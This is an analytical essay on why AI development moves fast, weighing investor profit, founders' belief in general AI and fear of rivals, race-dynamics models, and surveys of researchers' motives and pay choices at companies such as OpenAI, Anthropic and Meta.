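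Investors can also make money before the company does. Someone who pays $500 million for a tenth of the company before the first run can sell that stake for $1 billion a year later if buyers value the company at $10 billion by then. Those buyers expect the company to make profits, or expect someone else to pay even more for the stake.

Anthropic's investors have done well in this way. They valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, and at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options, when it sold shares to the public in November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. About $72.4 billion of that came from notes that investors could exchange for shares and from similar instruments. The notes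 became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. Most of the reported loss was therefore a gain for investors rather than money Anthropic had spent.

Companies also base their computing purchases on expected sales. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, more than its total revenue from 2023 through 2025, so past sales could not have paid for it. It has since committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup spending on this scale, and warns that demand for Anthropic's products may already be nearing saturation.

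The problem with this reply is that if every loss counts as a bet on future profit, no loss, however large, could show that a company had some other motive. A fairer test is whether investors value a company less after bad commercial news. In October 2026, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. Technology shares were falling generally at the time, so the disclosure may not have been the only cause. But investors who cared only about the mission would have had little reason to lower their valuation.

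Some investors can also profit by doing business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google own parts of the company, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC were among the companies that bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale. A chip maker can profit from Anthropic's orders even if the shares do badly. This is still a profit motive, and a fairly immediate one, but it makes these investments weaker evidence that investors expect the AI developers themselves to become very profitable.

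### Needing money and wanting it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and tried to operate without investors. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and attracting talented people, and that no existing legal form would let it raise the money and keep to its mission.

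This is some of the best evidence for the profit view, because the same people had already tried the alternative. By their own account, they still wanted general AI that would benefit everyone. But their estimate of the cost had risen, and people with that much money to invest wanted a return.

The journalist Brian Merchant (2024) doubts that OpenAI was ever as selfless as it claimed. In *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, he argues that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had business aims from the start, including slowing Google down. He relies partly on a biographer's view of Musk's private feelings, which is weak evidence. He argues more convincingly that OpenAI and its competitors improvised their business models, partly to pay for computing and partly to satisfy investors.

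ChatGPT, OpenAI's first hugely popular product, then changed what Google did. Google researchers had invented the Transformer, and the company had a head start of several years on language models. But it held back from releasing a similar chatbot, in part because it feared bad publicity. When ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022, Google declared a "code red" internally and hurried to release a competitor. It did so because a rival had shown that there was a market and might take it, not because its researchers had become more curious. However, the immediate effect was on commercial deployment, and a company can release a product sooner without improving the underlying model.

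Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described this pressure at his own company. He left OpenAI partly because he thought it gave too little attention to safety. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible", and that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, also reports his view that a company which sat on the sidelines would lose and cease to exist. Because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, Amodei had little to gain from the admission. His account of his own company is therefore better evidence than Hinton's guesses about other people's motives.

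He sounded different in November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Because he made the promise on the day of the listing, it is weaker evidence than the complaint in February. The company did have more room to be patient, with about $79 billion coming as its share of the proceeds. Its co-founders hold just over half the votes, so the new shareholders can't outvote them. But the share price will affect how cheaply Anthropic can raise more money, and the company will have to pay for its computing whether or not a model is ready.

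Amodei's complaint also shows why a company can chase revenue even if its leaders aren't greedy. A chief executive who wants to cure diseases faces the same computing bill as one who wants to be rich, and either must drop out if he can't find customers or investors to cover it. Replacing greedy executives with idealistic ones might therefore change the pace of AI much less than cutting off the money would.

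### The choice of general AI

Profit is a weaker explanation for why these companies decided to build general AI systems. They could have made programs that translate contracts or find cracks in aircraft parts. Such programs are easier to test and can do less damage when they fail, and plenty of companies earn good profits from them.

The usual commercial argument for general AI is that its market is far larger than the market for narrow products. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, the prospectus effectively suggests a market of $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of knowledge work done worldwide in 2025. A system that captured 1 per cent of this would earn $400 billion a year. A one-in-twenty chance of that is worth $20 billion a year on average, more than most narrow products could earn.

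The calculation depends entirely on the one-in-twenty chance of success, and investors can't get that number from a desire for profit. In May 2019, two months after OpenAI restructured, an interviewer asked Altman how the company would make money. He said that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and he said he really believed it. There were no sales from which he or his investors could have estimated the chance of success, so they had to believe in general AI before it could look like a good investment.

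Merchant argues, more cynically, that talk of general AI attracts investment, staff and corporate customers. It probably does, and this could explain why companies talk about it so much. It explains less well why they spend so heavily trying to build it, since talking about it costs much less.

The market does not clearly favour the riskier choice. Amodei has argued that safety and sales go together because businesses want models they can easily control and understand, as Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) noted. He is probably right about harm to customers, since a business doesn't want an assistant that deletes its files. But customers have less reason to choose a supplier that prevents harm to other people, because they don't suffer it themselves.

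Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research might improve its models faster than it could develop the safety measures they would need. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. A business that only wanted to sell useful software would not need to take this risk unless it believed that a self-improving system was within reach and that somebody else was about to build one.

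## The case that belief in general AI and fear of rivals drive progress

The third view is about why companies tried to build general AI at all. On this view, the founders of the leading companies came to think it would arrive whatever they did, and each wanted to be the one who had it, or at least to keep it from someone worse. Governments reason about other governments in much the same way. Curious researchers and hopeful investors still matter, but mainly because the founders need their work and money.

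People could want general AI for dozens of reasons, such as ending disease, bringing back the dead, or gaining prestige from having built it. Many of these wishes, like the end of disease, could come true no matter who built the system. But fear of a rival grows as the rival makes progress, so one developer's success gives the next a reason to speed up.

### What the founders wrote to one another

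OpenAI's founders argued about their reasons in private, and much of the argument is now public because Musk sued the company, claiming that Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court never ruled on anyone's motives, but the emails and notes from the case are better evidence of them than interviews, because the people who wrote them were not addressing the public.

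On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and a month later he described its mission as creating the first general AI. Altman's reason for starting, that others would do the work anyway, was the same thought Hinton had used to console himself for research he had already done.

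Google had bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed at general AI, the year before. Musk told the court that Google then had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By the time he testified, he owned a competitor of OpenAI and had a reason to describe his motives generously, but his old emails are consistent with his testimony. Fear of DeepMind led directly to more spending in February 2016, when Brockman asked Musk how far to go in matching rivals' pay offers and Musk told him to go higher. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won.

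The founders also thought general AI might come soon. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of the students behind AlexNet and by then a leader of OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. He also expected robotics to be completely solved within three years, which did not happen. Musk was OpenAI's main donor and the message was about the need for more money, so the forecast, though private, may have been part of a sales pitch.

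Two months later, Sutskever and Brockman raised the same fear about Musk, who wanted to run a planned for-profit company and own most of it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which they objected that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, could create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

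People who wanted only a profitable company would hardly have quarrelled over who might rule the world with it, but money was part of the quarrel too. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a note Brockman wrote that month, in which he asked himself "what will take me to $1B?" He added that Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Because those terms threatened both the mission and the fortune, his resistance to them can't show which he cared about more.

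Microsoft, which paid most of OpenAI's later bills, did not need to believe in general AI to invest. Worry about a rival may have been reason enough. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people there were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims when the company decided to invest billions of dollars. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Microsoft was also looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research.

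Anthropic's founders, several of whom came from OpenAI, reasoned much as Altman had. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they wrote that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within ten years, and that they weren't confident it would go well. They conceded that nearly everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". The forum commenter kouteiheika quoted a later passage in which Anthropic describes building a potentially very dangerous technology as "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues there that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, has also argued that safety researchers need frontier models to experiment on.

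Each company founded on this reasoning makes the reasoning look more correct to the next company's founders. OpenAI's founders started it because they feared leaving Google alone at the front of the field. Distrust inside OpenAI then helped lead to the founding of Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after quarreling with OpenAI. Altman's premise that somebody would build general AI anyway was therefore partly a prediction about the actions of people who accepted it.

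### Why developers who prefer to go slowly go fast

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to go slowly, with plenty of time for testing, or fast. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each developer, counting everything that developer cares about.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

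If A expects B to go slowly, A gets 4 by going fast and only 3 by going slowly. If A expects B to go fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by going slowly. A should therefore go fast whatever it expects, and so should B. They end up with 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither developer is greedy or reckless.

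Belief in general AI helps explain why a slow developer with a fast rival would expect a payoff of 0. In an ordinary market, the company that comes second still sells something. If the slow developer got 2 instead of 0, it would do better to stay slow than to speed up and get 1, so only one of the two would go fast. For both to race, each must think that coming second is worth almost nothing, which is easier to believe about a system that could outdo everyone at nearly everything than about a better photo app.

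A promise to go slowly doesn't solve the problem, because whoever breaks it still gains. Verification can solve it if each developer can respond when the other speeds up. Suppose the two choose again every quarter, inspectors report what each has done, and each goes slowly only as long as the other does. A developer that speeds up gets 4 in the first quarter and 1 in each quarter after that. After two quarters it has 5, but it would have had 6 if it had stayed slow.

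If the inspectors took a year to notice, the cheat would collect 16 instead of 12 and would end up worse off only if the contest lasted more than six quarters. Developers who think general AI is a year away may expect to win before any response can hurt them, so verification has to work faster the closer they believe general AI is.

OpenAI's founders recognized the danger of a race to build general AI. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The charter they published that April committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building general AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. However, the charter left the details to later agreements and gave rivals no way to check whether OpenAI would keep its word.

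### How much caution a race costs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up to win a race to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

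A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε. The expected gain and loss balance when

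s = µ / (e × n)

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Two bitter enemies with e = 1 and µ = 1 each choose s = 0.5, which makes a disaster as likely as not.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Role of skill µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
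|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams and a greater role for skill both reduce the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. The teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks.

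This need not contradict the example of A and B, where checking on the rival helped. Inspectors there reported how fast each developer was going, and the other could respond. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how strong their rivals are but have no agreement to enforce. Public test scores are more like the information in the model than the inspectors' reports, since they show who is ahead but nothing about precautions. Secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder to build, as the paper notes.

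The model is more useful for understanding safety than pace. Teams in the model can't become more capable by buying more computers, which is how AI companies mostly try to get ahead, so it can't show how much sooner a race would bring general AI. It also assumes that the first AI decides everything. OpenAI's founders believed something close to this, but it remains a prediction.

### Rivalry between states

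Governments paid for AI out of fear of one another long before OpenAI existed. In 1983 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, started the Strategic Computing programme, partly in response to a Japanese project to build computers that could reason. The programme spent roughly $1 billion over about ten years, and its goals included a self-driving vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. It produced useful research, but researchers lacked the methods to build the machine intelligence its planners had hoped for.

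By 2017 China had replaced Japan as the feared rival. That July Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about Beijing's plans for AI. He commented that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI change from a non-profit to a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some later date, to a government project. Trump made the same kind of argument in September 2026, when he said that a slowdown would let China take over. He assumed that the rival would go fast, in which case a country that goes slowly gets nothing.

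Keep the Future Human, an essay that opposes the race to general AI, accepts that curiosity led AI research until about five years ago but argues that researchers are "no longer in charge of the process". According to the essay, companies and governments now want power, and military leaders ask in private how to get general AI first, though outsiders can't check this last claim.

The essay's better argument is that a government races because it expects to control whatever it builds. If nobody could control such a system, the winner would be no safer than the loser, and the prize of 4 in the table would not be real. A government that accepted this would have no reason to go fast, even if it completely distrusted its rivals.

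### The mission as marketing

Merchant argues that talk of general AI and its dangers served as marketing for OpenAI whether or not its founders believed it, and he grants that many clearly did. He finds that OpenAI often used the term AGI when it needed money. It first made AGI its official goal in its April 2018 charter, soon after Musk left the board. In February 2019 it let reporters try a text generator that it considered too dangerous to release, which brought it more attention than anything since its launch. It announced its for-profit company a month later, and in July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft with "beneficial AGI" in the headline.

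The founders' private messages partly support him. Before the 2015 launch, Brockman wrote that the announcement most needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to those OpenAI wanted to hire. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could stop sharing its science later, but that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". According to notes of a September 2017 call, Musk said that in moving away from a pure non-profit they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". OpenAI published those notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to answer Musk's lawsuit, so it had good reason to pick passages that embarrassed him.

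The timing is weaker evidence against sincere belief than it seems, because people who sincerely believe in general AI also have to explain it when they ask for money. Merchant himself notes that OpenAI and Microsoft did not mention AGI when they announced a far larger deal, worth $10 billion, in January 2023. Altman had also named general AI as the mission in his email of June 2015, nearly three years before the charter. He was trying to win over a rich donor at the time, but he did not pick up the idea later as a slogan.

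### Telling belief from marketing

We would expect someone who uses a mission only for advertising to drop it when it becomes expensive. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to Roytburg, and in 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in its for-profit arm, which suggests that he believed in the mission. But in notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published, Brockman questioned how deep that belief went. He asked why Musk wouldn't risk his personal fortune or give up on Mars if he really thought AGI would come first and "change everything".

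A sincere believer in general AI may still refuse to fund a project he thinks is hopeless, however much he fears its competitor. In December 2018 Musk put the probability that OpenAI would matter compared with Google at 0 per cent unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

Amodei's case is similar. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman, it offered Amodei the top job or a merger with Anthropic, and he turned down both. Dubach says in *Two Anthropics* that Amodei could not have given up more to show his credibility. He gave up the chance to run the field's leading company, but he kept his own, and its shares later made its founders extremely rich. He couldn't have known that in 2023, so his refusal is some evidence of belief, though he may also have preferred to be his own boss.

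*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders broke or quietly weakened safety commitments and lobbied against strong regulation. If the charge is true, the company's mission may have been advertising, but a sincere developer in a race would also be tempted to drop any precaution that its rivals did not share. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak had raised this problem with the company's founding statement. He noted that its founders, funders and staff would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a claim to resist them needed much more justification than the statement gave.

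Decisions in which the mission and the business conflict would reveal more about a developer's motives, especially if nobody outside is watching. A developer might hold back a profitable model because of a danger its customers would never notice, or let a rival's inspectors see how fast it was progressing. Public appeals for everyone to slow down, such as Amodei's in September 2026, require much less sacrifice. A sincere developer caught in a race would want all of them to slow down together, but so might a company that was ahead and wanted to stay there. OpenAI's charter sets a much harder test. To keep its promise, the company would have to give up both the sales and the prize and help a competitor finish first.

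## What AI researchers say they want and what pay they refuse

Researchers also have to choose between money and their other motives, and do so more often than companies because employers compete to hire them. Economists have used these choices to estimate how much pay scientists will give up for freedom in their research, and scientists and programmers have said in surveys what they want from their work. There is much less evidence on AI researchers, and much of it comes from the executives who employ them.

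### What scientists give up for science

Comparing average salaries doesn't show how much pay scientists give up for scientific freedom, because the most able scientists tend to get more pay and more freedom. Suppose a highly regarded biologist gets two offers of $100,000 from firms that let their staff publish results, and one of $110,000 from a firm that doesn't. A less regarded biologist gets one offer of $70,000 from a firm that allows publishing and two of $77,000 from firms that don't. Each would have to accept about 9 per cent less to publish, but the offers that allow publishing still average $90,000, against $88,000 for the others.

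The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in 2004 by comparing the job offers that each of a group of postdoctoral biologists had received. Employers offered the same person less for jobs that involved more science, even when Stern left out universities. As in the example, the pattern depended on comparing each person's offers with one another.

However, publishing can also help a scientist's career. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, point out that a scientist may accept lower pay today because she expects her publications to bring her higher pay later. Her employer should then expect to pay her more in future or lose her. So Stern's result is good evidence that scientists accept lower pay to do science, but we can't tell from it how much of the pay they give up is due to curiosity.

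Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their opportunities to publish. The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give up publishing for no extra pay, while others would hardly give it up for any salary.

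This variety matters for a company that wants to keep its AI research secret. It doesn't have to compensate every recruit for lost recognition if it can hire people who never much wanted it. It may find this harder with the best candidates, since those who thought themselves very able, or who came from top universities, wanted more money to give up publishing. (They were also more expensive to hire when they could publish.)

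Researchers also sort themselves before they apply for jobs. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed over 400 PhD students in science and engineering. Students who preferred a career in industry cared less about independence, publishing and recognition than those who preferred a university, and more about salary and access to resources.

Such differences can distort pay comparisons. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* finds a 28 per cent gap between academic and industrial wages, which falls to 13 per cent after allowing for self-selection and other differences between the two groups. More than half of the apparent pay penalty for working at a university therefore came from differences between the people being compared.

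### Whether motives change what researchers produce

Researchers' reasons for working matter little to progress unless they affect the results. *What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) examined whether they do, using American survey data on 1,707 people with doctorates who did research, development or design for private companies. The respondents rated the importance of seven features of a job from 1 to 4. Intellectual challenge averaged 3.75, independence 3.56 and salary 3.49, while contribution to society came last at 3.25.

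The scientists' ratings for challenge and salary were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. In this sample, those who cared more about hard problems did not tend to care less about money, as people who argue about whether researchers are curious or greedy often assume.

Sauermann and Cohen then counted the US patent applications that named each person as an inventor over five years, which averaged 3.66. They controlled for experience, industry, type of work and many other differences. People who scored one standard deviation higher on challenge and independence, a fairly typical difference between respondents, had about 19 per cent more applications, or roughly 0.7 extra for an average inventor. The same difference in the importance of salary went with 15.9 per cent more, or roughly 0.6 extra. A stronger wish to contribute to society had no significant link with patent applications.

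When Sauermann and Cohen took working hours into account, the links between motives and patents hardly changed, so hours explain little of those links. Longer hours still went with more patents, and the statistical model predicts 87 per cent more applications at 59 hours a week than at 40. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that motives affect how people work, for example by leading them to choose harder problems or consider a wider range of solutions.

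Success may also change what people say they want. An inventor who earned little from her patents may tell herself that she never cared about money, and one who did well may develop a taste for challenge. To reduce this problem, Sauermann and Cohen used ratings from 2001 and patent counts from 2003, but each count covered the previous five years, so many of the applications probably came before the ratings. More reassuringly, the number of patents people had did not predict how their ratings changed between the two surveys. However, the data lacked direct information on bonuses, and people who care about money may choose companies that pay for patents.

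### Programmers who work without pay

Many people write open-source software, which anyone may use and change, without pay, so it should be a good place to look for intrinsic motives. In *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, Lakhani and Wolf (2005) surveyed 684 developers on 287 projects, about a third of those contacted. Each could choose up to three reasons for contributing. Intellectual stimulation was chosen by 44.9 per cent and improving their skills by 41.3 per cent, while 58.7 per cent needed the software themselves, for work or for something else. Only 11 per cent chose their reputation among other open-source developers.

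About 40 per cent of the developers were in effect paid, either directly for the project or because they worked on it in office hours with a supervisor's knowledge. Of these paid developers, 43.1 per cent mentioned intellectual stimulation, against 46.1 per cent of the volunteers, a difference that could easily be chance. They averaged 17.7 hours a week on open-source work, against the volunteers' 11.7. Lakhani and Wolf saw no sign that pay weakened the link between feeling creative and working longer hours, although psychologists have found in experiments that rewards can reduce people's enjoyment of a task.

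Feeling creative predicted the hours developers spent on a project almost twice as strongly as pay did. But all the factors together explained only 18 per cent of the variation in hours, and people who spend a long time on a project may come to find it more creative. The developers could also choose their projects, which most employees can't.

Curiosity may fade once programming becomes a career. Of the 15 software engineers interviewed for *Why Do We Code?* (2025), 14 mentioned curiosity as a reason for studying the subject, but none gave it as a reason for practising it. Other intrinsic motives, such as passion and creativity, lasted into their working lives. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that engineers can still enjoy their work after curiosity is no longer a reason they do it.

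People outside science and programming also love their work. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs works both there and at Oxford. A third of those in work valued their job for its own sake, and the share was about the same among rich and poor and among office and manual workers. Many AI researchers say they would hate to do anything else, but so do plenty of people in occupations without rapid progress.

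### What AI researchers say

In *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) surveyed researchers who study AI for games about their motives. He wrote to 114 lead authors of papers from two conferences in 2021 and invited them to pass the survey on to their co-authors. He received 27 responses and cautions that the numbers are anecdotal. Respondents rated personal interest highest as a motive for their work, at an average of 4.7 out of 5, and commercialisation lowest, at 1.93. Those under 30 gave commercialisation an average of 1.5. About half of respondents had already mentioned personal interest in an open question that came before the ratings.

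Cook also read the AI papers from one of the conferences to see what reasons they gave for the research. Not one mentioned that the researchers found the subject interesting. Many said that a method would save game developers time or money, and some cited the size of the games market. Cook had never seen a paper in the field justify the claim that automation saves time or money. Researchers probably included some of these commercial reasons because papers are supposed to have them.

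The field's papers therefore make it look much more commercial than its members say it is. But the survey could understate commercial motives. Cook cites earlier research in which many scientists were reluctant to talk about being motivated by money, and he thinks his own respondents may have been too. Young researchers may also give money a low score because they have fewer chances to sell their work. And people who study games often love them; some of those Cook had met were former professional players.

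No public survey appears to ask a representative sample of frontier developers' staff why they do their work. The larger surveys of AI researchers cover other topics. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, reports answers from more than 500 researchers on whether AI systems could have feelings or suffer. Companies may have surveyed their own employees and kept the results private. For now, outsiders have to rely mostly on which jobs these employees take and what their employers say about them.

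### The offers from Meta

In June 2025, news reports said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million to staff at rival AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Burleigh (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* that at least seven people left OpenAI for Meta. Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. This is hard to check because he can decide afterwards who the best people were.

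Amodei said that fewer people had left Anthropic than had left other companies. He had talked to "plenty of people" at Anthropic who turned the offers down, including some who "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Anthropic refused to raise individual salaries in response, and Amodei said people stayed because they believed in the company's mission.

We know too little about these refusals to treat them as strong evidence. Amodei is the only source, and a chief executive who wants to keep his staff has good reason to praise their loyalty in public. He did not say how many people had refused or how much Meta had offered each of them. Burleigh also gives retention rates for employees hired over the previous two years: 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Meta looks less attractive on these figures, but they do little to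 show that Anthropic's mission keeps people there, because DeepMind, whose parent company earns most of its revenue from advertising, had kept almost as large a share.

Staying could also be the better-paid choice. Employees of such companies usually receive their shares in stages and lose the ones still to come if they leave. Suppose an Anthropic engineer is due to receive shares worth $20 million at the company's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, and Meta offers her $100 million. She seems to sacrifice $80 million if she refuses. But at the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic reached in 2026, her shares would be worth

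$20 million × 965 / 183 ≈ $105 million

as long as the company had issued no new shares in the meantime. New shares would dilute her stake, meaning that she would own a smaller fraction of the company. If they reduced it by 15 per cent, she would have about $90 million. At the valuation of about $1.5 trillion when Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, she would have about $139 million even after the same dilution. She could have refused Meta out of greed alone and come out ahead.

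She didn't know any of this when she refused. Suppose she expected Anthropic either to reach $965 billion or to stay where it was. Ignoring dilution, refusing would pay on average only if she put the chance of the rise above 94 per cent. For a colleague with the same offer and $60 million of shares still to come, a chance of 16 per cent would be enough, because his shares would be worth about $316 million after the rise. The first engineer almost certainly expects to lose money by staying, while the second may be staying because he expects to gain. Outsiders who see both turn down $100 million can't tell which of them expects to lose money.

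The date of the offer also matters. In August 2025 Burleigh still valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, which would have made the first engineer's shares worth less than $7 million. Someone who refused an offer then gave up far more on paper, although staff may have guessed that investors would soon pay much more for the shares. Turning down $100 million also takes less devotion if you already have enough to live on for life.

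Even the calculating colleague needed a reason to think that Anthropic might become five times more valuable. Belief in general AI may have made the shares look like a good bet, as with OpenAI's investors in 2019. A person's response to a salary offer therefore can't show whether that belief or a wish to get rich moved them.

### Asking candidates about money

By August 2026 Amodei seemed less sure of his staff's motives. An unnamed source told Axios that he had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* describes how people online found this funny, because Anthropic reportedly paid more than any other AI developer. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for one grade of software engineer.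 A company that pays this much will attract people who want the money, including some who also believe in the mission, and it can't easily find out how many would have come for less.

One applicant to Anthropic recalled being asked in an interview how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Two former employees said the question was new, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that candidates had already heard it in 2025. One poster wrote that they had admitted they would not be happy to see the shares fall to zero, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer.

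The question is a weak test of motive, though it may start a useful conversation. Candidates can guess the answer Anthropic wants and give it whether or not it is true. Some pay thousands of dollars for private coaching before their interviews. The question might even favour people who hide their interest in money over people who admit it. A candidate would reveal more by accepting a lower salary than another company had offered, if she did not expect Anthropic's shares to make up the difference.

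The motives researchers give for their work depend a great deal on who is listening. In their papers, the game researchers cited saving money, but in Cook's survey they cited personal interest. A candidate at Anthropic has good reason to talk about the mission. One person could honestly give all of these answers, since most people have several motives and mention the one that suits the occasion. Their answers are therefore better evidence that a motive exists than that it outweighs the others.

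### Computing power as a reward

Money and the pleasure of solving a problem are only part of what attracts researchers to frontier developers. The Next Web lists pay, computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to work in one's own way. Rival employers can match a salary more easily than they can match tens of thousands of processors. This may help explain why Meta soon lost several recruits to OpenAI after paying heavily for its new AI team, though some may have left for other reasons.

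Suppose a researcher leaves a university that pays her $150,000 a year and has almost no computing to give her. She joins a company that pays her $400,000 a year and lets her run experiments that cost $5 million. She then turns down a rival that offers her $1 million a year but only $500,000 of computing. A journalist might say she sold out when she left the university, and call her an idealist for refusing an extra $600,000 a year. She could have made both choices for the same reason, to find out whether her ideas work on a large scale.

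Her reason includes curiosity, but people could want the same machines for other reasons. Someone who wants recognition needs them to build a model that beats everyone else's, and someone on a mission to make AI safe may think that only the largest models are worth studying. In Roach and Sauermann's study, students who preferred industry cared more than the others about both pay and resources, so a survey that asked only about salary would have missed part of why industry attracted them.

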